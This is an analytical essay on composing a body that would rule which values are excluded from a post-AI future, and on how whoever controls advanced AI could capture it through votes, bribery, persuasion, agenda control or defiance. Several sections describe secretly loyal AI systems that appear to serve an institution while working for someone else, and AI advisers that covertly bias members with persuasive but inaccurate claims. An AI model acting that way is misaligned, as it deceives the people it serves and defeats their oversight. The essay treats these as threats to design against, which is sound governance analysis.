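# How to compose a body that rules on which values are excluded from the post-AI future

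## What the body decides and why its membership matters

Some philosophers and economists expect advanced artificial intelligence to make humanity enormously richer and eventually bring the resources of other stars and galaxies within reach. They also expect that a few early decisions could settle how people use those resources for a very long time. Because people disagree about how to use them, several writers have proposed that holders of rival values divide the future among themselves, or bargain over it, instead of letting one group take everything.

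Any such division of the future runs into values that most people would not want to receive a share, and some institution, here called the body, would have to decide which ones. No such body exists, so claims about how it would behave are inferences from comparable institutions, formal models and research on AI. The closest proposals are a global convention, suggested by the philosopher William MacAskill, and an "Intelsat for AGI", a multinational AI project modelled on the satellite consortium. The body's designer has to decide who sits on it, how they are chosen, how many votes an exclusion takes and how long members stay. The designer also has to account for the controller, meaning the government, company or small group with decisive say over the most capable AI systems. If the controller can get the rulings it wants whatever the other members think, it dominates the body, and the division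 of the future comes down to the controller's preferences.

### Why rivals might share

In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that society should first reach "viatopia", an intermediate state from which it is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Utopians aim at an ideal end state, but many utopias since Plato's look dystopian to later readers. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problem and then the next, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. MacAskill asks instead what a society would need whatever it ended up wanting. His provisional list includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. An exclusion is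 in tension with that list, because it permanently closes some futures to protect the rest.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that we can simply wait for everyone to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argue that people who start from different moral intuitions and reflect in different ways may drift further apart even with superintelligent advisers, and that many would ignore what their more reflective selves recommended. They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a future that common sense would call wonderful, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, each group gets nearly everything it hoped for. Groups can also trade when they differ over when they want resources or how much risk they will bear, and some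 resources can serve two views at once, as when people who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom build a society that has both. *Stratified Utopia* describes a lasting arrangement in which ordinary values get what is nearby and exotic ones get what is far away, and puts its likelihood at about 5 percent.

Self-interest can also favor an agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of pulling decisively ahead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, the gamble is worth ½ log₁₀(10,000) + ½ log₁₀(1) = 2, the same as a certain 100 units, so both would prefer an agreed half share of 5,000. They would have to agree early, though, because a side that is nearly sure of winning has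 little reason to sign.

Trade helps less when two views each want all resources for one specific use. It also creates two dangers that matter for the body. First, people can use threats to extract resources. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources, and Bob will probably think the world is worse for her presence whether or not he complies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could eliminate most of the future's value if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Second, a majority can ban something that it hardly cares about but that a minority values above everything else. An exclusion ruling protects against threats, since a group without resources has little to threaten with, but it is also the most complete ban possible.

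### Why a ruling might be permanent

In the past, bad rulings have usually been undone because rulers died and their successors thought differently, foreign armies invaded, or soldiers changed sides. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person, could remove those causes. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to change.

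They argue that AI minds could store a detailed set of values, and that digital error correction, with copies in many places, could keep the record intact for millions of years or longer. AI systems could then replace mortal officials in running an institution that pursues those values. If one of these systems might have drifted from the founders' aims, the institution could consult a restarted, unaltered copy or take the majority answer from many copies. An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming. They conclude that if most of the world's powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

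Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible, and they are less sure about keeping the AI systems loyal than about storage or defence. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) question the last step of the argument. They point out that no entity in history has had the dominance it assumes, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent such an entity from arising.

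That is a good objection to treating lock-in as the default, but it is weaker when applied to the body. An exclusion matters only if someone can enforce it in every share of the future. The likeliest way to get such an enforcer is for the major powers to agree on one, which is close to the condition Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set for lock-in. This suggests that a body with real force would tend to exist in the same worlds where lock-in is a live risk. However, they allow that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as change through votes or moral reflection. A designer could use that to make an exclusion hard to overturn by force but still open to change by argument.

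### Two cases

An exclusion ruling denies a set of values any share of resources, influence or protection in the post-AI future. People who hold those values could not spend stars or computing power on them, bargain on their behalf, or call on anyone to defend those values from interference. The ruling applies to values, not people. Under any decent version, people who hold excluded values would keep whatever is due to every person and lose only the power to spend it on those values.

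A creed whose adherents want other people tortured, as an end in itself, is about as clear a case for exclusion as there can be. People with nearly any other view would count its success as a loss, which leaves little room for trade. If its adherents controlled a galaxy, they would also be ideally placed to extort their neighbours, because they would sincerely want to torture people.

A community might want to spend its share on estates staffed by digital minds designed to enjoy serving and never complain. Somebody who thinks only pleasant experience matters may find nothing wrong with this, because both the servants and their owners are happy. Somebody who thinks servitude is bad however the servant feels will see a slave society whose slaves were designed not to rebel. Moorhouse and MacAskill use such minds as an example of a possible wrong that no victim will ever protest. Much past moral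 progress happened because wronged groups spoke up for themselves, which these minds would not do.

The body might prefer to forbid the practice and leave the community its share. Often it would not need to vote, because the threat of exclusion would be enough to change the community's values. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, then a defining practice of the church, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. A community that expected to lose its whole future would have a far stronger reason to revise its beliefs than the Mormons did. So the body would have power over values it never ruled on, and anyone who could credibly threaten a community with exclusion would have some of that power too.

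### Two ways to be wrong

The body can exclude values that deserved a share, or it can admit values that did not.

The main reason to fear wrongful exclusion is that confident moral verdicts have often been wrong. 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast interview with MacAskill, notes that Immanuel Kant, an early champion of universal democracy, thought that women had no place in civil society and that killing illegitimate children was acceptable. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) discusses a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen hold that a society benefits when some of its members develop unusual moral visions. Most of those visions will be mistaken, but a few, like that of the early abolitionists, may be real advances. Even this defence of diversity includes an aside that Nazis are not welcome.

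The loss from a wrongful exclusion can also be much larger than the share withheld. According to the trade argument, a minority with a small share can get much of what it cares about by trading with people who care less about those things. An excluded minority has nothing to trade, and if its values were the right ones, nobody else may be pursuing them.

Wrongly admitting a value is worst on views that weigh harms heavily. If a unit of resources can do 99 times as much harm as good, a creed whose followers use 1 percent of the future's resources for torture cancels all the good done with the other 99 percent. People who doubt that harms outweigh goods to that degree will worry more about wrongful exclusion, and much of the disagreement over how easily the body should exclude values probably comes from this difference.

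An ordinary democracy can correct both a wrongful exclusion and a wrongful admission. Goldstein and Salib stress that losers accept elections because they expect other chances to win, so every policy is provisional. Lock-in removes those chances. Correcting a wrongful exclusion requires someone to have kept resources in reserve, and correcting a wrongful admission requires someone who can still take resources back from a creed whose followers have had time to arm themselves. Once the resources have been divided, both conditions may fail.

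A controller could also cause either mistake on purpose. It could get a rival's values ruled out (a forced exclusion) or keep its own from being ruled out (a blocked exclusion), and under lock-in it would need to succeed only once. In the Forethought article *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges warns that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage. Concentrated power probably also means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future, as Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out. Membership matters because the members decide whether the body limits that narrowing or approves it.

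### The case against having a body

Perhaps nobody should have the power to exclude values from the future. Goldstein and Salib think that markets, democracy and entrenched rights can manage the far future, and they distrust new schemes that sound liberal in the abstract. They distrust viatopia, for example, because it aims at a threshold, namely a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Suppose a well-meaning clique that seized power had a 20 percent chance of reaching 50 percent of the best possible value, while liberal institutions would certainly reach 45 percent. The clique's expected value is 10 percent, but it offers the only chance of viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib cannot tell which path a viatopian should choose. They would put the most important protections beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the US Bill of Rights does.

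A fixed list of rules would extend that idea. One rule might forbid using any share to make an unwilling being suffer. It would stop the torturers without anyone having to examine their beliefs, and they could keep their galaxy as long as they tortured nobody in it.

Tyler John would go further and exclude nothing. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025) proposes aligning AGI to a process that responds to all of every person's values and to how strongly each person holds them. A 51 percent majority could not eliminate a strange minority ideal, and anything a person cares about would have some place in the future. Taken literally, that includes torture. A defender can answer that everyone else's horror also counts and would outweigh the wishes of a creed that values torture. But the creed might want to torture beings who do not exist yet. Those beings have no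 values to weigh until their makers create them, so their safety would depend entirely on how much others cared.

Both alternatives need somebody to apply them. The rule about unwilling beings does not settle the case of the digital servants, who are willing only because their makers built them that way. Deep democracy needs a method of combining values, and one option is Nash's, from bargaining theory, which John takes as one model. Nash's method chooses the outcome that maximises the product of (uᵢ − dᵢ) over all persons, where uᵢ is how well the outcome serves person i and dᵢ is how well i would do if the talks failed. Somebody must set the dᵢ. A controller that could seize nearly everything after a breakdown has a very large d, so it would also get nearly everything under the agreement. Somebody must also decide who counts as a person, and as Goldstein and Salib note, whoever could afford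 the most computing power might manufacture loyal AI voters.

AI systems could do the interpreting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine AI minds that learn from an institution's founders how to treat a wide range of edge cases. Forethought suggests using AI as an impartial arbiter of private deals, but concedes that the parties would have to negotiate the choice of model and prompt. In a dispute over exclusion, whoever built the models would be best placed in that negotiation.

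So the reply is right that rules need an interpreter, but it does not follow that the interpreter should be able to strip a whole creed of its future. The sensible response is to write the short list first and let the body exclude values only under that list. Anyone who dominated the body would then gain less, though its votes would still decide a case like the digital servants.

### Seven choices

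A designer has seven main choices, most of which can go together in one body.

- Seats by state: each government names a member.
- Population weighting: states with more people get more seats or more votes.
- Lottery: organisers draw members at random, usually adjusting the draw so that the group mirrors the population.
- Experts: somebody appoints members for what they know, which raises the matter of who appoints.
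- Guaranteed seats: certain traditions, meaning lasting communities of moral or religious belief, hold a place whatever their size.
- Supermajority or veto: an exclusion needs more than half the votes, or one group can stop it alone. Either makes wrongful exclusion harder and wrongful admission easier.
- Rotation: members serve limited terms and leave in batches or all at once.

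## How whoever controls advanced AI could take over the body

No single actor controls advanced AI yet. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability. She thinks this situation would be especially precarious in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

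In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These are partly gut estimates with wide ranges, so I would trust the ordering more than the figures. The ordering suggests that whoever controls advanced AI will probably be a government, or have one behind it, and will expect a seat on any international body.

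An AI company may be hard to separate from its government. *Secret loyalties in government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, lists what American AI companies need from the executive branch: export licences for chips, security authorisations, and contracts, including four the Pentagon signed in 2025 worth up to $200 million each.

Whoever controls advanced AI could try to force the body to exclude some values or to stop it from excluding others. It might force an exclusion by stretching the rule against the torturers' creed to cover a rival religion with harsh punishments. It will probably own many AI workers, so a ruling against digital minds designed to enjoy serving could threaten its whole workforce. It would have a strong motive to block that ruling even if it had no interest in dominating anybody.

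Blocking an exclusion is easier than forcing one. In a body of fifteen where an exclusion takes ten votes, the controller needs ten members to force one but only six to block one. A forced exclusion also leaves a ruling that shows who voted for it, while a blocked one may leave no record, because the question never came up or the vote fell short.

The controller can pursue either aim in six ways: it can hold votes, choose the members, pay or threaten them, shape what they believe, control the agenda, or defy the ruling.

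### Holding votes

The simplest route is for whoever controls advanced AI to take seats on the body or fill them with people who follow instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional scenario in which a government council takes charge of all American AI development and a company called Apex AI secures three of its nine seats. Three votes would not be enough to pass a decision, but they would be enough to block any that needs seven.

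Whoever controls advanced AI may control more votes than it formally holds. Cotra expects that every country's military could eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. A government that relied on the controller's AI for its defence would find it hard to vote against the controller, whatever its delegate thought.

A designer can look for this before the first vote by asking who can dismiss each member and what each member's government would lose if the controller cut it off. Once voting begins, the voting record is the best sign. A member who sides with the controller even when their own people plainly stand to lose is probably not voting independently.

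### Choosing members

A controller with no seats on the body can still influence who gets them. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described how this might happen in national politics. In her scenario, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates and increasingly leave that work to AI systems run by large technology companies. The systems are biased, so voters end up choosing among people who approve of what those companies are doing.

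The body would be easier to take over than a parliament, because it would have few members and the public would know little about them. By then, AI would probably do most of the work of finding candidates, checking their backgrounds and writing the shortlist. Whoever controlled that AI could make sure that their most capable critics failed the background check, and would not need to install loyalists.

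Comparing the shortlist with the full list of eligible candidates can help show whether whoever controls advanced AI has skewed the selection. If the controller's critics make up a third of the eligible candidates but none of the shortlist, somebody should ask why. Outsiders can only make this comparison if the organisers keep the full list and let them see it.

### Payment and threats

The controller could also leave the members in place and buy their votes. 80,000 Hours imagines AI systems working intensively to win over each member of Congress individually, with offers of money and superhuman help in the next election campaign. Members of the body would have governments or communities behind them, and the controller could offer those groups computing power, medicines or protection that nobody else can supply, or threaten to withhold them. Formal models suggest that paying only for pivotal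 votes, the ones that change an outcome, can be very cheap, and evidence suggests that rich states already use aid to influence votes in international bodies.

The traditional defence against vote-buying is the secret ballot, which works because the buyer cannot check how a member voted. Surveillance weakens this defence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists surveillance and the targeting of political opponents among the uses a state could make of AI systems loyal to its leader. It does not discuss ballots, but the same surveillance could reveal how members voted.

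Suppose the controller promises a member a payment P if it believes she voted its way, and it guesses votes correctly with probability a. She can expect aP if she complies and (1 − a)P if she does not, so her incentive to comply is the difference, (2a − 1)P. If the controller can only guess at random, a is 0.5 and the bribe gives her no incentive to comply. If it guesses correctly 60% of the time, it has to offer five times as much as it would under an open ballot for the same incentive. At 90%, it has to offer only 25% more. The same arithmetic applies to threats.

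So the controller needs only a decent guess at how a member voted, and the member's messages, drafts, meetings and questions to an AI assistant would supply one. Guessing is easier in a small body, and a unanimous result reveals every vote. The organisers could publish only whether an exclusion passed, not the count, and have members deliberate away from any device the controller could reach. That would make the guesses less accurate but still better than chance (a would stay above 0.5), and a rich enough controller could make up the difference by paying more.

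Observers can sometimes detect a bribe from its timing, as when a member's government gets cheap computing power soon after a close vote. Threats are harder to detect, since whoever controls the AI never has to carry out a threat that works.

### Persuasion and advice

Persuasion does not require anyone to be corrupt. It is also the route with the best experimental evidence.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average effect, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, was 9.4 points. Conversations moved people 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word AI-written message.

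The researchers also tested what made a model more persuasive:

- Instructions helped. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.
- Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent.
- Size helped less. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

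The common factor was the number of checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the settings that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, the models made 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30 percent were inaccurate.

This could both help and harm the body. A secret file on each member would apparently help the controller less than a great many plausible facts would. Others could also use AI to persuade. The researchers made a small open model, of a kind anyone can download, at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by using a technique that picks the most persuasive of a dozen candidate replies.

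A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters came back to practise against the same AI, they narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the last experiment, AI and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

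I expect the effects on members of the body to be smaller than on these participants, though nobody has tested that. The participants were online volunteers discussing policies that many had probably thought little about. People who knew more about an issue were somewhat harder to persuade, with AI's advantage over humans at 7.0 points among the less informed and 5.4 among the better informed. Members would also argue with one another for weeks, which no participant did.

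The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from the later experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would matter a great deal in an election campaign, but it is much less reassuring for a ruling that could be permanent, because the controller can talk to members in the week of the vote and their beliefs need to last only until the count. A second vote a year later would help only if the controller could not repeat the conversations.

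In the 2026 experiments, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The body could therefore limit how much text anyone may put before members and how fast. It would have to apply the limit to private conversations too, which is the difficult part.

#### Advisers with another master

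Members may never notice that an AI is persuading them if it is also their research assistant. 80,000 Hours worries that AI advice could lean slightly towards the companies that build the advisers, either because they trained it to or because nobody thought about how the training might skew it. Qureshi put to Hadshar the objection that people who know information comes from an AI will distrust what it says about the powerful. Hadshar answered that people learned to believe much of what they read on the internet, and that events may move too fast for anyone to keep up without AI to filter them. She asked how the Supreme Court will get its information in ten or twenty years. She added that people might stop using the systems if they were terrible, so mild bias may be more dangerous than severe bias.

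That argument concerns pressure on decision makers and doesn't measure how readily they defer. The persuasion experiments provide related evidence. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. So a member's impression that an adviser's briefings are informative is very weak evidence that the adviser can be trusted.

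The bias could also be deliberate and hidden. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar define a secretly loyal AI system as one that appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In their scenario, the head of an AI company replaces staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until governments are using systems descended from the compromised ones. In 2025 they thought it would be very hard to make a prominent model secretly loyal without anyone noticing. They expected it to get easier as AI took over AI research, since fewer people would be watching and outside auditors would have weaker tools than the company they were auditing. A secretly loyal AI adviser to the body could be honest and useful for years but mislead its user over a single exclusion.

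They also warn about exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and the strongest abilities in strategy and persuasion may never be public. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That lead is modest today but would be large if AI were improving itself.

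If whoever controls advanced AI is capturing the body by persuading its members, members who rely on the controller's systems should drift towards one view while members who use other advisers do not. When nothing else explains such a split, the advisers are the likely cause. The body could test this by assigning advisers to members at random and changing them between cases.

### Agenda control

Whoever controls advanced AI can decide the body's rulings without changing any member's mind if they choose what members vote on. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the companies' AI systems eventually draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, and the companies' security rules determine what information reaches the other members. This means the executives don't need to seize the council outright, although they could.

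An exclusion ruling has to define the values it excludes, and the wording affects who is covered. A ruling against "making minds that cannot want freedom" would cover the community with its digital servants and perhaps also the controller's own AI workers, while one against "keeping servile minds on private estates" would cover only the community.

The order of votes can matter just as much. Suppose three equal blocs are deciding whether to exclude that community's values, ban the practice but leave the community its share, or admit the community without conditions.

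| Bloc | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | Exclude | Ban | Admit |
| Reformers | Ban | Admit | Exclude |
| Libertarians | Admit | Exclude | Ban |

The libertarians rank the ban last because it would require permanent inspections of how people live. By simple majority, exclusion beats the ban, the ban beats admission, and admission beats exclusion, so there is no stable winner. If the chair first sets exclusion against the ban and then sets the winner against admission, admission wins and the community gets its share without conditions. If the chair first sets the ban against admission and then sets the winner against exclusion, exclusion wins and the community loses everything. Members vote honestly on the same preferences in both cases. A controller that could predict how members rank the options, which good AI should make easier, would know which order to ask for.

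Signs of agenda control include proposals that always arrive already drafted from the same source and questions that several members raise but never reach a vote. A simple test is whether the last ruling would have been the same if the body had voted on the options in a different order.

### Defiance

All of this assumes that the controller minds losing, and it may not. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, by twelve votes to three on the main points. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, so a better selection of judges would have made no difference.

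AI governance already has agreements that no outside body can enforce. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that executives of the largest AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

MacAskill's global convention has a similar weakness. He expects that the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". A panel of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would declare that an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States, having committed in advance, would then pause frontier AI development for a month and host a convention to draft treaties on matters such as space resources, new weapons and the rights of digital beings. Other countries that verifiably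 paused could send delegates to give input. MacAskill doubts that a more equal arrangement is politically feasible, and he compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he says was almost entirely an American text.

MacAskill considers the objection that the treaties would be unenforceable, since the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that it might choose to keep agreements it could break, and that the negotiators could add guarantees, such as requiring further AI development to go through an international collaboration. The first possibility depends on the goodwill of whoever is in office. The guarantee is more promising, but it works only if other countries get real control over the collaboration while they can still insist on it. To allow for that, MacAskill wants the convention held before any country is far more powerful than all the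 others, when other countries could still make effective threats to steal model weights (a model's trained parameters), withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Suppose that whoever controls advanced AI would lose V by complying with a ruling, and that if it refuses, other powers will punish it with probability p, causing it a loss of C. A purely self-interested controller complies only if pC is greater than V. The body's membership can affect p, because governments and traditions that took part in a ruling are more likely to stand behind it. But membership has almost no effect on C, which depends on what the others can still withhold or destroy. If C is close to zero, the controller can ignore even a perfectly composed body and lose almost nothing. A designer who suspects that this is the situation should work on the balance of power before choosing members.

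Whoever controls advanced AI might still want the body to exist. If an exclusion it imposes comes as a ruling from the body, other countries might help enforce it, or at least not object. Warning signs therefore include a controller that stalls only on rulings it loses, long delays, partial compliance, and having no one whose job is to check compliance.

### Giving members their own AI

The main safeguard against persuasion, biased advice and agenda control is to ensure that the people who check power have AI systems as good as those of the people who hold it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government* (2023) asked whether a president could veto other people's access to a powerful AI, and whether a rival candidate would have any access at all. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen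 the executive unless something specific counters it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing strategic abilities with representatives of all political parties, auditors and foreign governments, even when releasing them to the public would be unwise. They would not share military abilities widely, but they want several government bodies to oversee them. *Rapid fire governance*, an essay on upgrading democracy, goes further and would give every member of Congress AI as good as the executive's best. OpenAI has announced its own version, described in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, in which participating institutions will keep control of the evidence, outputs and findings.

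A person can control a model's outputs without having shaped the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best systems, the companies that build them can tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This weakens the safeguard for the body, because the members' systems would probably come from the controller. Members who get AI on the controller's terms could be easier to capture than members with no AI at all.

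Independent examiners therefore have to test the models. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models is inside the US executive branch. Its paper *Conflict of interest* proposes a technical team outside the executive that would test government AI for loyalty to executive officials and report to Congress. An international body would need a similar team that was not paid or staffed by whoever controls the AI. Hadshar warns that such checks can backfire. Audits that stop companies from planting secret loyalties also stop a well-meaning company from disabling its systems when a government abuses them, and government oversight of companies gives the government more power.

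The body would probably do best with AI advisers from at least two rival developers, running on computers that the developers cannot access. This is possible while the leading companies are only months apart in AI development. If one company gets far ahead, members will have to either use its adviser, which they cannot trust, or settle for a weaker one that they can trust.

A weaker independent adviser would still be useful. In the 2025 experiments, a single model with web search rated the accuracy of the persuaders' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Checking a claim is often easier than winning an argument, so the adviser might catch a good share of a stronger system's falsehoods. It would help much less against a case built entirely from carefully selected truths.

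## Allocating seats to states, equally or by population

Governments are the obvious members because they already send delegates to international organisations, and enforcing a ruling would require their armies, courts and inspectors. Some governments do not represent their people's values, and no way of dividing votes among them will fix that. A designer who seats them anyway has to decide how many votes each one gets, which largely determines how many governments anyone would need on their side to control the body.

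There are four usual ways to allocate votes among states. Each state can have one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. States can have votes in proportion to population, or to the square root of population, a compromise that the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. Or they can have votes in proportion to what they contribute, as shareholders do in a company.

Worldometer's *Population by country* lists every state's 2026 population, based on UN estimates. Leaving contributions aside for now, those figures give different groups of UN members the following shares of the votes.

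| Group | One state, one vote | By population | By square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 least populous states | 50.3% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 65 least populous states | 33.7% | 0.9% | 7% |
| India and China | 1.0% | 34.8% | 9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4.2% | 2% |

The UN has 193 members, so 97 make a majority. The 97 least populous, from Hungary down to Tuvalu, have 285 million people, or 3.4 percent of humanity. If each state had one vote, these 97 could pass an exclusion by simple majority against the wishes of every other state. A two-thirds rule would raise the number needed to 129, but the 129 least populous states have only 8.8 percent of humanity. The rule would also let any 65 states block an exclusion, and the 65 least populous have 78 million people, fewer than Germany.

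Equal votes protect small peoples. Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom of about 800,000, would have one vote in 193 if states voted equally and about one in 10,000 if votes followed population. A designer who worries most about wrongly excluding unusual values has some reason to give Bhutan the larger share.

Allocating votes by population favors the largest states. India has 17.8 percent of humanity and China 17.0 percent. Blocking a two-thirds vote takes more than a third of the votes, so India and China together could block any exclusion, although neither could do it alone. A controller in China would start with half of a blocking minority, and one in the United States with about an eighth.

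### Votes and power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The usual measure of power is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, although Penrose had the idea first. A member's index is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which its own vote decides whether a ruling passes.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a ruling needs 51. A ruling might be supported by neither B nor C, by B alone, by C alone, or by both. A is pivotal in every case except the first, because even B and C together have only 50 votes, so its index is 3/4. B is pivotal only when A supports the ruling and C does not, and C is pivotal only when A supports it and B does not. Both have an index of 1/4, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

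The threshold matters as much as the weights. If the same ruling needs 67 votes, A and B both have to agree, so each has an index of 1/2 and C's vote never makes a difference. If A has 52 votes and 51 are enough, A decides every ruling alone.

Penrose applied this kind of reasoning to the citizens each delegate represents. Suppose a country has N voters who decide independently, each as likely to vote one way as the other. One voter changes the national result only if all the others split evenly, which for large N has a probability of about √(2/πN). That is roughly 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million, so a citizen of the larger country has a tenth as much influence over their own delegate. To give both citizens the same influence over the body, the larger country's delegate needs ten times as much power as the smaller country's, even though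 that delegate represents a hundred times as many people.

Square-root weights are hard for either large or small states to exploit. Someone trying to block a two-thirds vote would need to control the 18 most populous states or the 133 least populous. In 2004 two researchers at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków proposed these weights for the Council of the European Union, where member governments vote. They chose a threshold that would make each state's power match its weight as closely as possible. The same formula would put the threshold for the UN's members at about 55 percent. Higher thresholds bring large and small states closer to equal power, and under unanimity their power is exactly equal.

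The assumption that people vote independently is doubtful for questions of value, though. If most people in a country share a religion, their opinions about excluding a rival creed will tend to move together, so a large country's vote reflects a shared view more than chance. This is a reason for weights closer to population. The Banzhaf index has a similar limit, because it treats every combination of supporters as equally likely, while someone trying to control the body would choose a combination on purpose. A designer can use the index to find members who have no power. To find out how easily somebody could take over the body, the designer also has to look for the group that is easiest to win over among those that can decide a vote.

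### Aid for votes at the Whaling Commission

The best evidence on the price of a small state's vote comes from a long dispute over whaling. Each participating government has one member and one vote on the International Whaling Commission. The *1946 Whaling Convention*, as published by the NUS Centre for International Law, requires a simple majority of those voting for most decisions and three-quarters for action under Article V, which covers the rules on catching whales. Some accounts instead give the threshold for major decisions as two-thirds.

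In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan has since led the members who want whaling to resume, while the United States, Britain and France have opposed it. Any country can join for a modest fee, even if it is landlocked. Among the landlocked members, Mongolia and Mali vote with Japan, while Switzerland and Luxembourg vote against it. Membership grew from 40 countries in 1991 to 70 in 2006. Votes are public, so a donor can check whether the countries it aids vote as it wants.

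Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, used this dispute to test whether donors pay for votes. Using voting records from 1991 to 2006, he counted a country as on Japan's side in any year when it voted with Japan on more than three-quarters of the proposals. His aid data covered the amount per inhabitant that 148 countries received from Japan, the United States, Britain and France between 1982 and 2006. For each recipient, he compared the change in Japan's aid after the country joined Japan's side with the change in aid from the three opposing donors. A country that was becoming more open to the world might get more aid from every donor, but that would be unlikely to raise Japan's aid and lower the others'. He also controlled for population, income, trade, voting at the UN and regional trends.

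Japan's aid to a country was about $9 per inhabitant higher one year after the country joined its side and about $18 higher after two years, and it stayed at that level. Japan gave the average recipient about $7 per inhabitant. Its aid to these countries had not been rising before they switched, which suggests that Japan was rewarding them for switching.

The evidence that the other side punished them is weaker. Aid from the United States, Britain and France ended up about $19 per inhabitant lower, but it had started falling three or four years before the countries joined Japan. Once Dippel allowed for that earlier decline, the apparent punishment disappeared from his main results, though some remained when he looked only at countries that were already members. Governments that were losing Western aid may have looked for another patron, or Japan may have sought them out. Dippel could not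 determine which from his data.

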